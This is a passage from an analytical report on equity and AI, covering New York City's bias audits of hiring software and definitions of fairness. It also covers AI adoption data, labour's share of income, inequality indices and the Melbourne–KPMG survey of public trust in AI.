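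The law also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal disparities that separate ratios obscure. In the city's second example, women have a ratio of 0.82 relative to men, which is above the guideline, but Asian women have a ratio of only 0.33. Some disparities don't appear in the separate ratios at all. Suppose software advances 40 of 100 Black men, 20 of 100 Black women, 20 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 white women. It advances 60 of 200 people of each sex and of each race, so the separate ratios are all 1.00, even though Black women and white men are half as likely to advance as Black men and white women.

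But more groups also mean more chances for a low ratio to appear by luck. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations. If the software tossed a coin for each applicant, and each of the fourteen combined groups had 20 people, the luckiest group would typically have about 14 people selected and the unluckiest about 6. The lowest ratio would be around 0.45, even though the software treated everyone alike. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding age, disability and pregnancy, which the law leaves out, but adding any of these would make the groups smaller still. Auditors can pool data from several employers to get larger groups, but then the ratios may not describe any single employer.

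### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement of the law began. They searched as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

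The study can't show whether the 95 percent of these employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer in this group might not use software that the law covers, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software is exempt. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it is hiding or has posted somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law. The compliance rate would be 100 percent if only the 18 employers that published audits used covered software, but 10 percent if 180 of the 391 employers did. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

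A missing audit doesn't show that the software is biased either, but it gives some reason to think that the published audits are more favorable than a full set would be. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below the guideline. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit may be a sensible gamble for an employer, because a year of fines at the highest rate comes to $547,500, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

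Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the gap between this figure and 9 in 386 could come from counting audits instead of ratios. If each ratio had an independent 9 in 386 chance of being low, about 42 percent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

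More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible because the city's definition divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An employer can post such an audit even though it doesn't show how the software treats real people.

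### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its hotline to make test complaints about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The measure of compliance was also unreliable, since two sets of officials reached such different results from much the same evidence.

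Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies in the sample came from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. The review therefore also could not catch employers that had published no audit.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and check audits more thoroughly, but declined to search for violations nobody has complained about or to study why complaints are so rare. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because its hotline misdirected most of the test complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the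 main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares newer laws that take other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no audits, although courts there may consider whether an employer tested for bias. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) also orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithms affect the city's own workforce. That study may produce better evidence about one large employer, but it won't show what private firms are doing.

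A public register would solve more of the problem. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file an audit with the enforcing agency before using the software, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. If employers without such software also had to file a short declaration saying so, a missing entry would itself be a violation.

### Missing demographic data

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. The city doesn't let auditors infer missing answers from names or other data. This rule avoids misclassifying people, but the ratios then describe only those who answered.

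Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no information. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The city's first worked example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. If they gave neither sex nor race, the limits are as follows.

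| Group | Selected / known applicants | Published ratio | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 / 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Black applicants | 170 / 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 18 / 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 |

The calculation holds the rate of the most-selected group fixed, so some ratios can exceed 1. In the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

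Auditors could narrow these ranges without asking anyone for more information, because the employer knows which of the 250 people the software selected. If the software selected 115 and rejected 135, the lowest possible ratio for Black applicants rises to 0.63 and the highest falls to 1.09. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the number selected, which the law doesn't require.

Auditors report similar difficulties. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software at their firm, Eticas, to produce the city's audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper on the work, lists data requirements, data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the matters that other cities should handle better.

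### Three definitions of fairness

Even with complete data, the impact ratio measures only one kind of fairness, which is whether software selects people from each group at the same rate. It doesn't measure whether the people selected can do the job. Two other definitions of fairness take ability into account. Equal error rates means that the software makes mistakes equally often in each group. Equal predictive value means that a recommendation is equally likely to be correct for applicants from any group.

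Four quantities, each calculated separately for every group, make these definitions precise:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software selects.

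The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that they are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting applicants. In a group of N applicants, Np are qualified, and the software selects Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every qualified applicant it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, for a total of Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this total by N(1 − p), the number of unqualified applicants in the group, gives the formula.

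Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B is.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
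| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The false-positive rates must differ, because p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, while the rest of the formula is the same for both. They could be equal only if the base rates were equal, or if the software never selected an unqualified person or never selected a qualified one. The impact ratio is 20/50 = 0.4, far below the guideline.

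Fixing one measure makes another worse. If the employer raised group B's false-positive rate to 20 percent and kept the false-negative rate the same, the software would select 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from that group. Its recommendations would then be right 80 percent of the time for group A and 50 percent for group B. If the software selected half of each group, at least 300 of the 500 people selected from group B would be unqualified. If it selected a fifth of each, it would reject at least 300 of the 500 qualified people in group A.

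### Which definition fits which decision

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both races. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

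A false positive in court can keep a harmless person in jail, which is a strong case for equalising false-positive rates there. In hiring, a false positive gives an interview to someone who can't do the job. Applicants have more reason to fear a false negative, which rejects someone who can. The formula allows both equal false-negative rates and equal predictive value, as in the table, where a qualified person in either group has an 80 percent chance of an interview. Someone who cares mainly about qualified applicants getting an equal chance would have little reason to object to that software. The gap in false-positive rates also shrinks as base rates converge. If 45 percent of group B were qualified, its false-positive rate would be about 16 percent, close to group A's 20 percent.

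Equal predictive value matters most to the person who acts on the recommendation. If recruiters notice that recommended applicants from one group perform poorly more often, they may discount every applicant from that group, including the best ones.

Equal selection makes most sense when nobody has a trustworthy measure of who is qualified. It is also the easiest of the three to audit. An employer knows whom its software rejected but never learns how those people would have done in the job, so it can't calculate either error rate. It could estimate them by interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants and assessing them the same way as the rest. This would take time, but a law requiring equal error rates would be almost impossible to enforce without something like it.

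### When base rates come from injustice

These base rates may be wrong, because employers often judge who is "qualified" from supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice. Suppose that supervisors overlooked half of the good workers in group B, so that 400 of its 1,000 applicants are qualified rather than 200. The software selects only 200 people from the group, so it must reject at least half of the qualified ones, although its measured false-negative rate is 20 percent. Equal error rates and equal predictive value would not reveal this problem, because the employer calculates both from the same faulty ratings. The impact ratio of 0.4 doesn't depend on those ratings, so it would still be a warning.

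A base rate can be accurate and also result from injustice. If group B went to worse schools, fewer of its members may be able to do the job today. Selecting both groups at the same rate would then mean hiring people who can't yet do it or turning away people who can. Some would accept this result because otherwise each generation passes the disadvantage on to the next. Others would say that schools and governments owe the remedy, not the employer. No fairness formula can settle that disagreement, but an employer can check whether the job requires each qualification and whether it could train people instead. The business necessity test in New York State's law involves a similar check, so a low impact ratio is a good reason to investigate before reaching a verdict.

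### When the software passes and the employer does not

Hiring software usually produces a shortlist, and people make the final choice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 45 women. Its impact ratio for women is 0.90. Interviewers then hire 20 of the shortlisted men and 12 of the shortlisted women.

| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advances applicants | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
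| Interviewers hire from the shortlist | 20 of 50 | 12 of 45 | 0.67 |
| Whole process | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.60 |

The ratio for the whole process is the product of the other two (0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60). The city's audit covers only the first row, so the employer could publish a ratio of 0.90 while hiring women at three-fifths the rate of men. The published ratio can also be worse than the ratio for the whole process, if interviewers make up for a skewed shortlist. Two stages can each pass while the whole process fails, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.72.

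Research on fairness has a similar gap, since 88 percent of the 367 fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues collected assess a model or its output. If the aim is fairer hiring, the law should require the ratio for final hires as well as for the software. Employers already know whom they hired, so the extra cost would be small. Even that ratio would leave out people who never applied, and it wouldn't measure who gains or loses income as AI spreads through the economy.

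## Equity across society in the use of AI and the income from it

Fair hiring affects only who gets the jobs that exist. AI may also change how many jobs there are, what they pay and who owns the software that does the rest of the work. Judging equity across society first requires choosing whether to compare access to AI, income, exposure to harm or influence over decisions.

A society can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Suppose a city gives every resident a free AI assistant. Its largest call centre then replaces most of its staff with software, and a company builds a noisy data centre in the poorest district without consulting anyone who lives there. Access becomes more equal, but income, exposure to harm and influence become less equal. Something similar may be happening in the United States. Anthropic (2026) reports that use of its Claude models became noticeably more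 even across American states during 2025, and in 2026 workers' share of national income fell to a record low.

Countries can be compared reasonably well on access and income, but data are much poorer on AI incidents and on how much say people have over the AI systems that affect them. Incident counts based on news reports depend on what editors cover, and no standard statistic measures people's say.

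### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular estimates of AI use by country. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI. The United States, which makes many of the strongest models, ranks 21st with 31.3 percent. Microsoft also compares AI use in the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) has the figures for 2025.

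| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening and says that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast as in the South in the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but adoption in each region grew by about 8 percent relative to its starting level, so the ratio between them has barely changed. Both measures are valid. The difference in points shows how many more people in every hundred use AI in the North, while the ratio shows whether the South is growing quickly enough to keep pace.

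The averages also do not show where most users live. Microsoft's world figure of 16.3 percent for late 2025 implies that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the Global North, so roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users were in the Global South.

### How companies estimate use per person

Microsoft can't observe everyone who uses AI, so it estimates the number of users. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company starts from anonymised usage records from its own software and adjusts them for people's access to devices and for use on phones. Microsoft then divides the estimate by the working-age population. The original version of the paper covered 147 economies and found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

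A simplified example shows how much the adjustments matter. Suppose a country has 10 million people of working age, and Microsoft's records show 1 million of them using AI on Windows computers. If Windows runs on two-thirds of the country's computers, the estimate rises to 1.5 million. Adding people who use AI only on phones brings the total to 2.25 million, or 22.5 percent, if there is one of them for every two computer users, and to 3 million, or 30 percent, if the two groups are the same size. The phone adjustment probably matters most in poor countries, where many people have no computer, so the estimates are likely to be least reliable where equity is the greatest concern. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that data coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

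Anthropic measures the amount of use instead of the number of users. Its AI Usage Index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country where the two shares are equal scores 1. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. In data from two months later, India was nevertheless among the five countries with the most Claude use in total, so a national total is a poor measure of access.

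Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person tends to have a 0.7 percent higher index. If that relationship holds at all income levels, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7). The index covers only Claude, though, so a country whose residents prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model will score low however much AI they use.

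Neither company's measure shows why people don't use AI. Some lack an internet connection or can't afford one, some find that the models work badly in their language, and others aren't interested. Developers seem able to lower the language barrier, since Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

Use is also only a proxy for benefit. Microsoft counts anyone who used an AI product during the period, so a person who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Measuring how much people use a product would separate the two, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that engagement on social media tracked attention and revenue and was never a good proxy for users' wellbeing. They see the same pattern in chatbots that flatter people to keep them talking. A country could close the gap in use with such chatbots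 without making people better off.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working. The rest goes to profits, rent, interest and some taxes. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

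Workers can earn more even when labour's share of income falls. If a country's income rises from $100 to $120 and labour's share falls from 55 to 50 percent, workers' income rises from $55 to $60. US income has been growing quickly. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent after inflation. Profits rose by $206 billion, also at an annual rate. In an economy of about $33 trillion growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before inflation, that is roughly two-fifths of the quarter's extra income.

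Another official series, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), gives a higher share of 52.8 percent. It covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The 49.6 percent figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. Both series are at record lows.

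AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. S&P Global (2026) puts workers' average share at 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. More than half of the drop since the 1990s therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

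### How much AI has to do with it

Economists have a clear account of how AI could lower labour's share. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital such as machines or software when capital becomes cheaper:

capital's income / labour's income ∝ (wage / cost of capital)^(σ − 1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares never change, because when capital gets cheaper, firms buy just enough more of it to keep total spending on it in the same proportion to wages. If σ is above 1, they buy more than that. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income and capital becomes half as expensive relative to wages. Labour still receives 60 percent if σ is 1, but only about 51 percent if σ is 1.5.

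In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that AI agents should raise σ because they are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations. The cost of agents is also falling fast. He regards a lower labour share as the surest sign that firms have adopted agents. His measure of that share excludes taxes on production and imports, because neither workers nor owners receive that money. It fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but it did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026, so he does not find this sign of adoption.

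The correction matters because US customs duties have risen sharply. Suppose a firm's sales of $100 include $55 for workers, $40 for owners and $5 in duties. If duties rise to $10 and the firm raises its prices to cover them, workers receive $55 out of $105, so their share falls from 55 to 52 percent. If duties are excluded, their share is $55 out of $95, or 58 percent, in both cases. But Prakken's data end before the record lows of the second and third quarters, and he accepts that national figures may not show early effects in vulnerable industries.

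*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It compares the recent fall in labour's share, of 1.6 percentage points from the pre-pandemic level, with earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later. It also rose in the 2020 recession and fell during the recovery. The analysis also finds that almost all of the recent fall came from changes within 14 broad sectors rather than shifts of activity between them, as in the previous two recessions.

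The study doesn't discuss AI, but its result doesn't rule out AI as a cause. If a bank replaced clerks with software, labour's share would fall within finance, which is the kind of change the researchers found. But their breakdown ends in 2024, when few firms used AI agents. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who similarly says that recent productivity gains predate AI.

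Others find the fall more worrying, whatever its cause. The economics blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, notes that the share has been falling despite low unemployment, which usually helps workers bargain for more. He expects no early reversal. The economist Brent Neiman considers several technical explanations for the longer decline, including more expensive housing, new accounting rules for software and research, and tax laws that encourage small-business owners to pay themselves in profits. He points out, however, that labour's share also fell in other countries and within the largest American companies, where housing and taxes matter much less.

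Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, takes a middle position in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He sees relatively little displacement of workers so far, though there are signs of it among younger and less experienced people in some sectors. He thinks who gains from AI depends in large part on competition between AI companies. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, small businesses can use it and the gains will spread, but if a few firms dominate, the gains will go mainly to their owners.

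The evidence up to early 2026 therefore suggests that AI played at most a small part in the fall. Little can be inferred from it about the following two quarters, and it is difficult to show what caused a change in any of these measures. Statistics by industry would be a better early warning than the national share, because any effect of agents should appear first in the industries that use them most.

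### What labour's share leaves out

Labour's share measures how income is divided between labour and capital, not between rich and poor people. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, while the dividends that support a retired nurse count as capital income. If a company cut its executives' pay and used the money to pay higher dividends to pension funds, labour's share would fall, and inequality might fall too.

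ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, also disputes that shareholders are taking the difference. Between early 2015 and early 2026, dividends and interest paid by private firms rose by 52 percent, while the income of households and government rose by 72 percent. Most of the growth in profits was in earnings that firms kept to reinvest, which rose by 168 percent. But the argument is weakened by the fact that shareholders own these firms and may still benefit from the retained earnings through a higher share price.

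### Measuring inequality between people

The Gini index, also called the Gini coefficient, measures the gaps between people directly. There is a simple way to calculate it without a Lorenz curve:

Gini = average gap between two randomly chosen incomes / (2 × average income)

The average gap includes cases where the same person is chosen twice. For example, the incomes of four households might develop in two ways as AI spreads. In outcome A they earn $18,000, $30,000, $36,000 and $40,000. In outcome B they earn $20,000, $22,000, $60,000 and $120,000. The average gap in A is $9,000 and the average income is $31,000, so the Gini is 9/(2 × 31), or 0.15. In B the Gini is 0.38.

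The Gini takes no special account of the poor. In outcome A, moving one dollar from the second-poorest household to the poorest lowers it exactly as much as moving one dollar from the richest to the second-richest. Anyone who thinks the first transfer matters more needs another measure, such as the index that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equivalent income / average income)

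The equivalent income is the amount that, if every household had it, would give the society the same total welfare as the actual distribution. It depends on ε, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For any ε other than 1:

equivalent income = [average of income^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

With ε at 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone and the index is always 0. With ε at 1.4, the equivalent income is about $29,100 in A and $38,000 in B, so the index is 0.06 in A and 0.32 in B. On this measure, moving a dollar to the poorest household in A does about ten times as much good as moving it between the two richest.

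The two outcomes also show why an inequality index is a poor target by itself. B is far more unequal than A, but its equivalent income is higher because the extra income more than offsets the wider gaps. A government that aimed only for a low Atkinson index would choose A, although welfare is higher in B under the index's own assumptions.

### Distributional weights

The same assumption can be used to judge a single policy. A distributional weight multiplies each gain or loss according to the income of the person it affects:

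weight = (average income / person's income)^ε

With ε at 1.4, a dollar counts as $2.64 for someone with half the average income and as $0.38 for someone with double the average. Suppose a city can pay for only one of two AI services. The first would save $100 a year for each of 1,000 households with half the average income, and the second would save $200 a year for each of 1,000 households with double the average. Without weights, the second service is worth more, at $200,000 a year compared with $100,000. With weights, the first is worth $264,000 and the second about $76,000.

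The value of 1.4 comes from US policy. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations. The revision let agencies use weights based on median rather than average income, and suggested an ε of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but recommends no weights. In the United Kingdom, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, lets departments use weights with an ε of 1.3, so that a pound counts 2.46 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median.

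Economists estimate ε partly from how people behave, for example how much they save or how much insurance they buy. These estimates vary, and behaviour can't show how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. Leaving out weights is also a judgement, because it sets ε to 0. In practice, income in one year can be a misleading measure of how well off someone is. A law student may have a low income and excellent prospects, and a retired person with a small pension may own an expensive house.

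### Four views of a fair distribution

Philosophers and economists disagree about what makes a distribution fair, and the ranking of outcomes A and B can depend on which definition is used. The table uses $25,000 as a hypothetical minimum income.

| View | What it compares | Outcome A | Outcome B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.38 | A |
| Priority to the worst off | Lowest income | $18,000 | $20,000 | B |
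| A sufficient minimum | Households below $25,000 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Distribution belongs to tax policy | Total income | $124,000 | $222,000 | B |

People who value equality object to the gaps themselves, often because large fortunes can buy political influence. The standard objection to this view is "levelling down". If the richest household in B lost $60,000 and nobody gained, the Gini would fall, but it is hard to see whom that would help unless the fortune gave its owner power over the others.

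On the priority view, what matters is how badly off people are, not how far they are behind others. The strict version in the table counts only the poorest household, much as the American philosopher John Rawls judged economic inequalities by their effect on the worst-off group. Under this version, a one-dollar gain to the poorest household would justify any loss to the other three. Distributional weights express a more moderate version, in which everyone counts but the poor count for more. This version also favours B, which has the higher equivalent income.

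On the third view, the aim is for everyone to have enough. This suits access to AI fairly well, since a government could guarantee every school a connection and a capable model regardless of whether some firms use a hundred times as much. But the result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. With a minimum of $19,000, only the poorest household in A would fall short, so B would be better.

The main argument for leaving distribution to tax policy is that redistributing through AI rules can waste money. With the weights above, a rule that cost someone with double the average income $2 and gave someone with half the average $1 would pass easily, because the loss counts as $0.76 and the gain as $2.64. A tax and a cash payment could probably make the same transfer and lose less of the money. On this view, AI rules should aim for the larger total income. In B, taking $20,000 from the richest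 household and giving $10,000 to each of the two poorest would produce incomes of $30,000, $32,000, $60,000 and $100,000. Every household would then be better off than in A.

That argument is strong if the transfer happens, but a legislature may never pass the tax, and without it B leaves two households below the minimum. The argument is weakest for gaps between countries, because no government can tax an AI company's owners in California to pay households in Nigeria, except through foreign aid. Money is also a poor substitute for safety or a say in public decisions, so a government that relied on its tax system to distribute income would still need to measure who is exposed to harm from AI and who has influence over it.

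## Public trust and the Melbourne–KPMG survey of 47 countries

The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG ran one of the broadest surveys of public trust in AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each. Respondents came from online survey panels and answered between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

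### What the survey asked

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They measured it with seven questions, including how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system, to share information about themselves so that the system could do a task for them, and to "trust AI systems". The scale ran from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing). The average score was 5.3 in Nigeria, 3.8 in the United States and 3.2 in Finland.

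The headline percentages count everyone who was at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI as willing. On that basis, 46 percent were willing, 35 percent were unwilling and 19 percent were neither. The summary's figure of 54 percent who are "wary" includes both the unwilling and those who were neither. It would be equally accurate to group the latter with the willing and say that 65 percent are not unwilling.

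Each respondent answered about one of four kinds of AI, assigned at random. Of those asked about AI in healthcare, 52 percent were willing to trust it, compared with 45 percent for AI in general, 44 percent for generative AI and 42 percent for AI in hiring and promotion. The overall figure of 46 percent is the average of these four, so asking about different kinds of AI would have changed it.

A separate set of nine questions measured what the report calls "perceived trustworthiness", meaning whether people believed AI systems to be accurate, safe and ethical. On average 58 percent did. More people were confident in AI's technical ability (65 percent) than in its safety and ethics (52 percent). These figures measure opinion and don't show whether any system deserves trust.

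KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on AI, and the report lists its "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader" as a contact. The report recommends that organisations invest in AI governance, which some would presumably buy from firms like KPMG. It supports this with the finding that 83 percent of people would be more willing to trust AI if safeguards were in place, but the questions mentioned no costs, so agreeing was easy. The university team says it worked independently. One result supports this claim, since assurance by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to an audit firm's business, was the least popular of the eight offered.

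### Richer and poorer countries

The largest differences were between advanced and emerging economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them.

| Share of respondents who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Consider AI systems trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
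| Consider current rules and safeguards adequate | 37% | 55% |

Some of this gap may come from who joins online panels. About 87 percent of Indian respondents and 78 percent of Nigerian respondents had a university degree, compared with 35 percent of Finns. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment can't correct for the absence of people who are offline. In both India and Nigeria, 92 percent of respondents said they used AI at least every few months, whereas Microsoft estimated that 13 percent of working-age people in the Global South used it in the first half of 2025. The two measures define use differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain the discrepancy.

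The worldwide figures also give every country the same weight, so Estonia's 1,000 respondents count as much as India's, despite India's much larger population. The 46 percent is therefore an average across countries, not an estimate for the world's population.

### Whether people use the scale alike

Comparing countries also assumes that equally trusting people give the same answer everywhere. Suppose each answer depends on a person's real trust and on local habits:

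answer = habit + (stretch × real trust)

"Habit" is how high or low people in a country tend to answer regardless of the question, and "stretch" is how readily they use the ends of the scale. If two countries differ in either, their average scores can differ even when their people trust AI equally.

Country scores average 4.46 in emerging economies and 3.83 in advanced ones, a gap of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale. If people in emerging economies tend to answer 0.6 points higher than equally trusting people elsewhere, that small difference in habit would account for the whole gap. There is no evidence that they do, and a habit of agreeing with everything can't be the full explanation, because people in India, an emerging economy, were the least likely to agree that AI needs regulation (48 percent), and people in Finland, an advanced one, were the most likely (86 percent).

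Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and other professionals translate them back. They also report that answers within each scale were consistent, which is a form of reliability. In describing their method, they do not mention testing for measurement invariance, which is whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in every country. Even that test would not detect a tendency for people in one country to answer every question slightly higher.

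A better check is to have everyone rate the same invented case, such as a hospital program that is right 95 percent of the time and whose results a doctor reviews. If Nigerians rate that case higher than Finns do, researchers can correct the other answers for that difference. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues tried this in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents had claimed more say than Mexicans, and the correction reversed the order.

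Comparisons within a country are safer than comparisons between countries because local habits in using the rating scale mostly cancel out. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, and that result holds even if Finns and Nigerians use the scale differently.

### Falling trust, 2022 to 2024

The team had asked people in 17 of the countries many of the same questions in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent, the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49 to 62 percent. The share of employees who used AI at work still rose from 54 to 67 percent, so use is a poor proxy for trust.

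Percentages can exaggerate such changes. In Japan the share willing to rely on AI halved, from 43 to 21 percent, but the average score fell only from 4.0 to 3.3. Many Japanese respondents must have been close to the line between "neither" and "somewhat willing".

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience has given people a more realistic view of AI's limits. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it didn't measure how good the systems were. Trust could also have fallen because people were growing too suspicious of systems that were improving. What people meant by "AI" had probably changed too, since few had used a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2022.

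### What people want from regulation

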